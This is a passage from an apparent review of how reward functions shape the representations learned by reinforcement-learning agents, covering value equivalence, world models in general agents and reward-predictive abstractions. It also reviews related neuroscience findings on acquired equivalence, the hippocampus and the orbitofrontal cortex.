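For example, suppose the agent earns s for naming the shape correctly and c for naming the colour, and the encoder can send one of two signals. Passing on the shape earns s + c/2 on average, since the agent has to guess the colour. Passing on the colour earns c + s/2, and using one signal for the red ball and the other for everything else earns ¾(s + c). Passing on the shape is best whenever s is greater than c, so every reward function that puts more weight on shape than on colour leads to the same encoding, whether the weights are 1.1 and 1 or 10 and 1.

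Agents with different capacities may still group objects in incompatible ways. Suppose six objects are worth 1 to 6, and the agent has to name an object's value and loses the square of its error. With two signals, the best grouping is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With three, it is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The group {3, 4} takes one object from each of the two earlier groups, so the agent with three signals isn't subdividing the groups of the agent with two.

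This model describes which information an optimal encoder would keep under a given reward function. Gradient learning may not find that encoder, and a hidden layer, unlike the model's encoder, has no fixed number of signals.

### Value equivalence

More reward functions also demand more of an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Such a model predicts the reward and the next state for each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate it needs to be. Value-based planning uses the model in one calculation, the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead under a policy π and scores the next state with some function v:

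T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here π chooses the action a, and the model gives the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both give the same result in this calculation for every policy and function in the sets.

Suppose a door leads to a square next to the red ball with probability 0.5, next to the blue ball with probability 0.3 and next to the blue box with probability 0.2. If only the red ball gives reward, the values of these squares are 1, 0 and 0. Any model that gives the first square a probability of 0.5 predicts the door's value correctly, even if it leaves out the box. If the agent must also plan for a task where only boxes give reward, the values are 0, 0 and 1, and the model must give the third square a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.3 for the second square, so only the true model predicts the door's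 value correctly for both tasks.

Grimm and colleagues proved the general result that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of sufficient models but never enlarge it. The true model always remains in the set if the agent can represent it, and it is the only one left once all policies and functions are included. They assumed a single reward function, but each additional reward function brings its own value functions, so it has the same effect.

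They also measured how fast the set shrinks. If the rewards are known, m policies and k functions leave at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

free dimensions in the transition probabilities, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The policies and functions have to be linearly independent, in the policies' case state by state. With ten states, four actions and four such policies, five functions leave at most 200 free dimensions and ten functions leave none. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones removes nothing. This matches the rank rule for linear networks, where a reward rule whose values are a weighted sum of the others' adds no new direction to the hidden layer.

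Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training a model with restricted capacity. One matched the Bellman calculation for a chosen set of functions, and the other predicted next states as accurately as possible. The first generally led to better policies in a four-room grid, the game Catch and Cartpole, especially when capacity was tight. A small model's capacity is apparently better used on distinctions that affect value. Grimm and colleagues left open whether the first method also produces a matching state representation.

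### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent with no explicit model of its environment must still have learned how that environment behaves if it is competent at enough goals. The agent receives a goal instead of rewards, such as reaching one of several states, either on the next move or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of up to n such steps, or several sequences joined by "or". The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

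The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must observe the state fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. The four-object grid meets this last condition only if we count the reset after each episode as part of the environment. Under these assumptions, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

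|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound still falls to 0.03 at about n = 5,000. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about this transition.

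The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals it cannot pursue together. Suppose a move across a slippery square succeeds with an unknown probability p. The agent can aim to succeed either at most r times in 100 attempts or more than r times. A competent agent tends to choose the more likely goal, so its choice switches at a value of r close to 100p. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at n such goals, not at every goal it could receive.

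By contrast, Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that cares only about its next move. It makes the best choice for every immediate goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the bound, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in an environment this small. The 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* addresses two of the remaining restrictions, as its title indicates.

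Because any single state can be one of these goals, every pair of states differs under some goal, so the common refinement of all the goals' partitions keeps every state separate.

But we can infer little about hidden features from the theorem. The method takes only the agent's choices as input, so it recovers the same model from two agents that make the same choices, even if one uses a shared code for the balls and the other uses separate codes. Transition probabilities are also constant for a given environment, so a network can store them in its weights without encoding them explicitly in its activations for a particular state. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Conversely, an agent that knows its environment but plans badly may fail their test, even though a probe of its activations might recover the model.

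### The arrangement of features learned from many rewards

To find out how the features are arranged, we have to return to a theory of learning. Take the linear network with small initial weights and one value output for each rule, and train it on "red objects pay" and "balls pay". If each output also has a bias, the hidden layer again has to supply only +0.5 or −0.5 for each rule. The table of these targets has two patterns of equal strength, so the objects end up at the corners of a square:

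| Object | Hidden vector |
|---|---|
| Red ball | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Blue ball | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Red box | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Blue box | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The first direction encodes colour and the second encodes shape. The step from blue to red is the same for balls and boxes, even if their inputs had nothing in common. The two rewards alone have produced a colour feature that doesn't depend on shape. Neuroscientists call this arrangement abstract, because a classifier trained to separate red from blue on balls also works on boxes.

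This makes the features reusable. Suppose a new rule rewards blue objects, and the agent keeps its hidden layer fixed and learns new output weights, starting from zero. It trains only on the two balls, with target values of 0 for the red ball and 1 for the blue one. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit these values, which are −1 for colour, 0.2 for shape and a bias of 0.4. These weights predict −0.2 for the red box and 0.8 for the blue box. Both predictions are wrong, but the agent prefers the blue box without having touched a box under the new rule. With a separate code, in which all four objects have perpendicular vectors, training on the balls would give it no preference between the boxes.

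If only the red ball is rewarded, however, the square's two features lead to the same errors that a linear network makes when its inputs are colour and shape, such as a positive value for the blue ball. A separate code can fit this rule exactly. The common refinement of the training rules therefore determines which objects the layer must distinguish, but not which new rules a simple output can read from it.

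Johnston and Fusi reported in 2023 that networks trained on many tasks at once develop abstract representations, whether they learn by reinforcement or from labelled answers, and that these representations help them generalise to new tasks. Their networks were nonlinear, so the effect doesn't depend on the simplifications above. The number of tasks only partly explains the effect. Rewarding the red ball in one task, blue objects in another and boxes in a third would also separate all four objects, but in the linear network the step from red to blue would no longer be the same for balls and boxes.

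### Predicting rewards or maximising them

An agent trained on only one reward function can still learn features that work for others. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared state groupings that let an agent maximise reward with reward-predictive groupings, which also let it predict future rewards.

Their first example is a 3 × 3 version of Column World. Because moving right is always best, an agent that only maximises reward can merge all nine cells into one group, while a reward-predictive grouping keeps the three columns separate. If the reward moves to the middle column, the agent should go right from the left column and left from the right column. An agent with a single group can't learn this because it can't tell those two columns apart, but an agent with three groups can.

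To check that this wasn't specific to one example or algorithm, Lehnert and colleagues tested all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states. They scored each grouping on one task by the reward an agent earned with it and, separately, by how well it predicted reward sequences. They then tried the best 5% by each score on other tasks. They repeated the test for column worlds, for 100 randomly generated tasks that shared a hidden grouping, and for small mazes with different walls and goals. In all three cases, the groupings chosen for prediction earned more reward on the new tasks than those chosen for reward.

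The predictive groupings did better even when all the groupings had exactly three groups, so the extra detail that predictive groupings often keep doesn't seem to fully explain these results. With three groups, their advantage shrank in the mazes, where position matters and no grouping into three is adequate.

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward prediction with value prediction, which is closer to what DQN learns. They trained representations of a 100-cell grid on one navigation task and reused them unchanged on another with different barriers and goals. The reward-predictive representation grouped neighbouring cells, and an agent using it often found a nearly optimal route from less data than an agent that treated every cell separately. The value-predictive representation grouped cells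 with similar values, which could be in opposite corners, and almost always led to a poor policy. In the failed runs, the agent did not reach the goal within 5,000 moves.

Corners with the same value under the old goal can require different moves under the new one. The result is therefore also relevant to any network whose hidden layer closely follows its value outputs. But Lehnert and Littman kept the representation fixed. A deep agent that continues to train could separate the corners again, though it would need more experience to do so.

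### Choosing among several learned groupings

A later task may need a different grouping from the first, so Lehnert and colleagues also studied an agent that stores several groupings and, for each new task, decides whether to reuse one or add another. They gave it sequences of 20 tasks built from two hidden groupings, one used in 75% of the tasks and the other in 25%. With a predictive score, the agent stored only two groupings and estimated their frequencies correctly. With a score based on maximising reward, it needed at least four or five groupings to do equally well, and in some settings it stored a new one for almost every task. The agent could see each task's full table of transitions and rewards.

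In the next experiment, the agent had to learn from experience in two 10 × 10 mazes that were mirror images of each other. Lehnert and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to each maze, either a light that switched on and off at random or a random colour in one half of the maze, which doubled the number of states to 200. The agent went through five tasks. In the first two, the predictive version learned one grouping that ignored the light and another that ignored the colour. It reused the right grouping in each of the last three tasks and learned them faster, even when the maze was the mirror image of the one where it had learned the grouping. The reward-maximising version reused a grouping only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

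The grouping transfers because it records only which states are equivalent. Successor features, which count the states an agent expects to visit, also depend on the agent's policy and the layout of the maze, and reusing them slowed learning. Lehnert and colleagues found a similar difference when an agent learned to play one guitar scale and then another. The predictive grouping merged fretboard positions that produce the same note, and this grouping remained valid for the second scale.

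Nearly all of these tasks had a hidden grouping that fitted them exactly, and the agents stored their knowledge in tables. The experiments therefore show how much a good abstraction helps an agent, but not whether a deep network would find one while learning from reward.

### When a distinction becomes relevant again

A reward-predictive grouping can also be too coarse for a new task. Lehnert and Littman showed this with a combination lock of three dials, each with five positions, which gives 125 settings. During training, the right dial was broken and spun at random, and the agent received a reward when the left and middle dials both showed four. Ignoring the right dial reduced the 125 settings to 25 groups.

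In the first test, the researchers changed the combination and reversed the direction of the left dial. An agent that reused the learned groups did almost as well as one with a hand-written rule to ignore the right dial. In the second test, the middle dial was broken, and the reward depended on the left and right dials. The agent that reused the learned groups did worse than one that started from scratch with all 125 settings. In both tests, an agent that used groups based on the old task's values did worse than one with no grouping.

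The agent failed the second test because training on the first lock gave it no reason to keep the position of the right dial. The training lock depends on the left and middle dials, and the second test depends on the left and right ones. A representation that works for both must be as fine as their common refinement, which distinguishes all 125 settings.

The missing information probably harms learning more than acting. An agent could open the second lock without seeing the right dial, by turning the left dial to two and then turning the right dial until it gets the reward. But with Q-learning, the agent has to learn this from values that average over the hidden positions, so the best move is harder to tell from the others.

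Neural networks face the same risk. In their 2022 work on clustering, Lehnert and colleagues found that a network trained on a single task could transfer to tasks with different transitions and rewards. They also suggested that one network may not serve every task, citing a version of their digit lock with a broken left dial. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a coarser abstraction creates more opportunities for transfer but makes the resulting behaviour suboptimal.

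Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, trained a deep network to predict rewards from images collected during random play. They passed the output of one of its middle layers to a PPO agent and to an agent trained with ACKTR, another actor-critic method. Both learned significantly better in tasks with a single goal. In one version, the network's target was γᵐ times a reward that arrived m moves later. This target is closer to a value than to a sequence of rewards, because two places from which random play reaches the goal equally soon have the same expected target. The agent also received an image of the goal, which may have helped to distinguish such places.

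An abstraction can also be learned without reward. *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives similar representations to states that follow each other closely in time, then merges states whose representations are similar. A single parameter controls how coarse the grouping is, from one group for all states to a separate group for each stored state. In a building, the groups tend to be rooms, which are useful for any task that involves going from room to room. But grouping states by closeness in time also relies on an assumption about which differences will matter. In the four-object grid, the objects stay in place during an episode while the agent moves, so this method would tend to merge states that differ only in the agent's position and separate states with different layouts, although the best move depends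 on both position and layout.

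## Reward and the similarity of representations in animals and people

Animals and people also learn to generalise more between two dissimilar stimuli when both have led to similar outcomes. Psychologists call this acquired equivalence (*The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood*). Most of the evidence is behavioural, but brain recordings suggest that some regions merge the representations of such stimuli while others keep them separate.

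### Four boxes and two sounds

Honey and Ward-Robinson (2001) trained rats in four boxes with different decorations. In boxes A and C, a tone signalled food and a clicker did not. In boxes B and D, the clicker signalled food and the tone did not. Robinson and Owens (2013), in *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants*, point out that food came on half the trials with each sound and half the trials in each box, so the rats could predict it only from the combination of sound and box. The sounds are like the two balls under rule D, and the boxes are like coloured borders that signal the phase, with two borders for each phase.

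Honey and Ward-Robinson then reversed the rule in every box for one group of rats and in half the boxes for another. The table gives the sound that signalled food:

| Box | First stage | Whole reversal | Part reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tone | Clicker | Tone |
| B | Clicker | Tone | Clicker |
| C | Tone | Clicker | Clicker |
| D | Clicker | Tone | Tone |

The rats in the whole-reversal group had twice as many combinations to relearn as those in the part-reversal group, but they recovered faster. This would make sense if the rats had come to represent A and C alike, and B and D alike, because the whole reversal kept these pairs together and the part reversal split them. If the rats had stored all eight combinations separately, the part reversal should have been no harder than the whole reversal.

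Two hidden units are enough to show the difference. Let each word stand for an input that is 1 if the box or sound is present and 0 otherwise:

u₁ = max(0, A + C + tone − 1)

u₂ = max(0, B + D + clicker − 1)

In the first stage, food comes whenever one of these units is active, so the output u₁ + u₂ predicts it correctly. After the whole reversal, food comes when neither is active, so the output 1 − u₁ − u₂ is correct and the hidden layer can stay the same. After the part reversal, the tone signals food in A but not in C. The tone in A and the tone in C both produce the hidden vector (1, 0), so any output computed from it is the same for both, and the hidden layer has to change.

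Robinson and Owens use an earlier model to explain how such sharing might arise. In this model, hidden units compete and only the most active one stays on. Suppose one unit wins when the tone sounds in box A, and becomes linked to food. When the tone sounds in box C, it tends to activate the same unit. Food follows, and feedback from the output keeps the unit active, which strengthens its link with box C. If the tone activates the unit in box B, no food follows, so the unit doesn't get this feedback and box B becomes less able to activate it.

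Robinson and Owens also tested people, who had to learn which of four fictional characters liked tennis and which liked hockey. Sixteen younger participants, with an average age of 21, recovered faster from a whole reversal than from a part reversal, though the difference was reliable only on the fifth trial. Fifteen older participants, with an average age of 64, learned the preferences but showed no such difference. A second experiment with four sports gave a similar result. Robinson and Owens suggest that the feedback in the model may be weak or absent in older people, so that each combination gets its own hidden unit. This explanation is tentative because each condition had only seven or eight people. If it is correct, two groups can learn the same task with different codes, as artificial networks do when they start from different weights.

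### Faces and fish

A widely used test for people pairs cartoon faces with coloured fish. *Examining the efficacy of a cardio-dance intervention on brain health*, the protocol for a clinical trial that uses the test, describes the steps. Participants learn by trial and error that face A goes with fish 1, then that face B does too, and then that face A also goes with fish 2. Finally, they choose a fish for face B without feedback. Someone who treats the faces as equivalent will choose fish 2, although they have never seen that pair. *Acquired equivalence associative learning in GTC epileptic patients* describes a version in which a second pair of faces goes with two other fish in the same way.

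A shared code would produce this choice automatically. If both faces have the hidden vector (1, 0) after the first stage, learning to choose fish 2 for face A strengthens an output weight along that direction, which raises the score of fish 2 equally for face B. If the vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same learning leaves the score of fish 2 for face B unchanged. Every correct choice brings the same feedback, so the faces share a correct response rather than a particular reward size.

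However, people can also pass the test with separate codes. When asked about face B, they might remember that fish 1 also went with face A, and that face A went with fish 2. Berens and Bird (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships*, found evidence for this kind of retrieval using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. People who generalised better had more activity during the test in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure essential for remembering events. Hippocampal activity late in learning also predicted generalisation, so some of the linking may happen before the test.

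Findings in patients are similar. *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood* summarises results from Myers and colleagues, who found that people with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning the pairs, while people with a shrunken hippocampus had trouble generalising. *Semantic content of visual stimuli has a greater impact on associative equivalence* (2026) still attributes learning the pairs mainly to circuits linking the basal ganglia and frontal cortex, and performance on the final test mainly to the hippocampus.

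### Opposite effects in two brain regions

Ballard, Wagner and McClure (2019), in *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning*, found that activity patterns in the hippocampus became less similar for stimuli with the same outcome. If the hippocampus supported generalisation by merging those stimuli, the patterns should have become more similar. They scanned 32 people who saw pictures of houses, faces or body parts, alone or in pairs, and then had to press a button quickly when a target appeared. A fast enough response earned 25 cents, so it helped to know when to expect the target.

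With the pictures labelled A, B and C, the target appeared on 70% of trials with AB or C and on 30% of trials with AC or B. Across all the trials that included it, each picture preceded the target half the time, so participants had to learn about combinations, as the rats did. Ballard and colleagues used "value" to mean how strongly a stimulus predicted the target, as estimated by a model of each person's learning. They compared the patterns of activity across voxels for every pair of trials.

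Stimuli with similar values had less similar patterns than stimuli with different values in the hippocampus, but more similar patterns in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps evaluate outcomes. Both effects grew over the course of a run. Visual similarity can't explain why the orbitofrontal patterns converged, because the two stimuli that best predicted the target, AB and C, have no picture in common, and neither do AC and B. Appearance probably doesn't explain the hippocampal result either, because sharing a picture had no detectable effect on similarity there.

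The orbitofrontal result resembles what a linear network with one value output would learn. The hippocampal result goes further than coding each stimulus separately, which would make stimuli with similar values no more or less alike than any others. One region can group stimuli by what they predict while another keeps the details that a different task might need, so it makes little sense to look for a single level of abstraction in the brain. Different layers of an artificial network could do the same, as in the two-layer solution for rule D.

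Behaviour also reflected more than one kind of representation. In the model that best fitted the participants' reaction times, 44% of each change in a stimulus's value spread to stimuli that shared a picture with it, whereas none would spread in a learner that kept the combinations fully separate.

Ballard and colleagues describe the value analysis as exploratory. They found no evidence that the medial orbitofrontal cortex identified individual stimuli. They could not rule out that it represented two ways of responding instead of value, because AB and C both predicted the target more often and called for a readier response. The maze experiment with DQN and PPO resolved the same ambiguity by separating states with the same role from states with the same best action.

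The result seems to conflict with the trouble that patients with a shrunken hippocampus have in generalising. One possible explanation is that the hippocampus stores events separately but could still link them at retrieval, when needed to answer a question. The task's requirements may also matter. Ballard and colleagues cite another experiment in which people had to imagine the value of two objects combined, and there the hippocampal patterns for a combination did contain information about its parts.

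### From eight states to four

In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) studied how people discover which features they can ignore. Thirty-three people learned which of two fruits each of eight cartoon characters preferred. The characters varied in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation, with two options for each. In each block of trials, only two of the three features determined the preferred fruit. Participants knew that one feature was irrelevant but not which one.

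Ignoring the irrelevant feature leaves four combinations. Suppose characters appear at random and one answer is enough to learn the right fruit for a character or combination. Seeing all eight characters then takes about 22 trials on average, and seeing all four combinations takes about eight. An even coarser partition into two groups, one for each fruit, would also fit the reward, but a learner can't form these groups until it knows the answers.

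Cortese and colleagues fitted two versions of Q-learning to each person's choices, one with eight states and one with the four relevant combinations. The four-state version fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks, or 47%. For most people, the eight-state version fitted better in the first block and the four-state version fitted better in the last. People who used four states more often learned faster and were more confident that they had done well.

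These figures describe strategies inferred from people's choices, not representations measured in the brain. The four-state model also has an unfair advantage because it is given the relevant features from the start. It learns faster than the eight-state model, so it will tend to fit blocks that people finish quickly. The link between abstraction and speed therefore partly follows from how the researchers measured abstraction.

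The fMRI data connect the shift to value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the medial orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the expected value of a participant's choice. On high-value trials, this activity was more strongly coupled to activity in the visual cortex, and people with a larger increase in coupling learned faster. The relationship between coupling and abstraction was not statistically significant.

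Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed between four-state and eight-state blocks, while overall activity in the hippocampus did not. A classifier could decode individual features, such as colour, more accurately from both regions in the four-state blocks, so using a coarser set of states evidently does not require these regions to lose information about features. Several prefrontal regions did carry less information about a feature when it was irrelevant to the current rule. Other prefrontal activity patterns predicted which fruit was correct, a distinction that corresponds to the two-group partition.

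To test whether value causes the shift, Cortese and colleagues brought 22 of the participants back for neurofeedback. Participants earned money for enlarging a disc on a screen, without knowing that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one feature of the characters. After two sessions, they each played 16 more blocks. The four-state model fitted 123 of the 176 blocks (70%) in which the rewarded feature was relevant, but only 90 of the 176 (51%) in which it was irrelevant. Practice alone should have helped equally in both kinds of block, so the difference suggests that attaching reward to a feature made people more likely to build an abstraction around it, perhaps by drawing their attention to it.

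### The same problem in new places

An abstraction can also carry over from one version of a problem to another. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained mice on a series of reversal problems. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into one port and then chose between two others, A and B. One gave a reward with high probability and the other with low. Once the mouse chose the better port on 75% of trials, the probabilities switched. The task resembles rule D without a cue, except that the rewards are probabilistic and a switch depends on the animal's performance.

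After ten reversals, the ports moved to new positions while the rules stayed the same. Over ten layouts, the mice needed fewer and fewer trials to adapt to a reversal. Samborska and colleagues then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, of three others. Each session used three layouts. Port A stayed in place, while the starting port and port B moved and sometimes took each other's positions.

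Representational similarity analysis showed that prefrontal activity depended more on the stage of the trial and on whether the animal had received a reward, regardless of where the ports were, while CA1 activity depended more on the physical port. CA1 even represented choosing port A differently in each layout, although the port's position and role never changed.

A decoder's errors showed the same contrast. Samborska and colleagues trained the decoder on one layout and tested it on another. With prefrontal activity, it mostly confused events at the same point in the trial, such as choosing A and choosing B. With CA1 activity, it tended to predict the event that had taken place at the same physical port during training.

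Both regions represented the same events. The time course of activity in one layout explained activity in another equally well in both regions, but the groups of neurons that were active together stayed more similar across layouts in the prefrontal cortex. A study of a single layout could therefore have missed much of the difference between the regions. The prefrontal code also generalised better for the mouse's current preference between A and B, which depends on rewards from several earlier trials.

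Treating different starting ports as the same resembles an MDP homomorphism, which merges states after relabelling their actions. But the prefrontal code only partly did this, because some prefrontal neurons responded to particular ports. Samborska and colleagues began recording after the mice had stopped improving from one layout to the next, so the recordings do not show how the general code developed.

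A preprint by Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, suggests that the order of training matters. Mice smelled an odour twice, for two or five seconds each time, and had to respond only if the durations differed. Bowler and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task, starting some of them only on trials that required a response. A classifier trained to read elapsed time from these networks on one type of trial worked much better on the other types than it did for networks without this early training. Mice with well-structured early training also generalised better, and their neural activity resembled that of the networks. But the networks learned from a specified target output, so the comparison does not isolate an effect of reward.

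### Comparing brains with trained agents

Most of the parallels between these brain regions and reward-trained networks are analogies. Ballard and colleagues did not compare orbitofrontal patterns with a deep agent's hidden layer, and Samborska and colleagues did not train an agent on their port task. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2025) uses a DQN agent to model how hippocampal activity changes between contexts, but notes that the network models neural activity only abstractly and is not meant to match a rodent's visual system. *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* (2026) describes networks trained on reward that reproduced the findings of an earlier monkey study and developed units resembling value-encoding neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex.

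In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) directly measured how closely the representations of DQNs resemble those of people. They scanned six people playing Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders for four and a half hours each. They ran the game screens through DQNs that had learned to play independently, and used the hidden activations to predict the activity of individual voxels. The activations predicted activity in visual, parietal and motor regions. In all but one participant, they predicted it better than the pixels, a network that had learned to compress images without reward, or a DQN trained on another game.

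The DQN for another game was trained on different images as well as different rewards, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The image-compressing network is a better control for reward because it learned nothing about values or actions. It still explained some brain activity that DQN did not.

Cross and colleagues also looked for features that a player can ignore. In Enduro, a driving game, the weather and time of day change the colours but not the right moves. DQN filters that carried less information about these changes were relatively better at predicting activity in the posterior parietal cortex than in early visual areas. This suggests that the brain removes irrelevant detail between these regions. However, most DQN filters still carried information about the weather.

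More recent comparisons concern memory and risk. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (2025) applied the same analysis to agents and to recordings from animals in a task with two navigation strategies, one based on places and one on the animal's own position. An agent with recurrent memory separated the strategies in a layer modelled on CA1. An agent without it did not separate them and could not learn both. In *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* (2026), people and agents inflated a virtual balloon at the risk of bursting it. In both, neural activity followed curved paths around an axis that tracked the balloon's size and predicted the expected reward. The axis somewhat resembles a magnitude code, but it could reflect size as well as reward.

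In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) changed the reward for both mice and agents. The mice used a joystick to move an object into a reward zone at the centre of a small arena, and the agents learned a simulated version with A2C. The researchers tried 1,620 combinations of network design and training settings and, for the detailed comparison, used one that performed well. Many units in the agents, like many neurons in the mouse cortex, responded most when the object was in a particular place.

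Suhaimi and colleagues then split the reward zone in half. For the mice, one side gave 10 microlitres of water and the other gave 1. In both the mice and eight agents, more neurons now responded most strongly on the side with the larger reward. A separate analysis indicated that this spatial tuning reflected value and not simply how often the object was in each place.

Other tests gave similar results. When the object moved independently of the controls, the agents lost nearly all the units that represented their policy, and the mice lost a similar share of such neurons. Silencing value or policy units impaired the agents, and suppressing the posterior parietal cortex reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of normal. But the evidence for value coding in individual mouse neurons was modest. Of the spatially tuned neurons, 22.9% matched the value function, compared with 17.9% expected by chance.

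Suhaimi and colleagues caution that similar representations do not prove that brains and agents learn in the same way, since learning to predict sensations could produce some of the same tuning. The shift towards the larger reward suggests that reward was at least partly responsible. The experiment shows that reward can change how many neurons respond to a place, but it did not test whether two objects with the same reward come to have the same representation.
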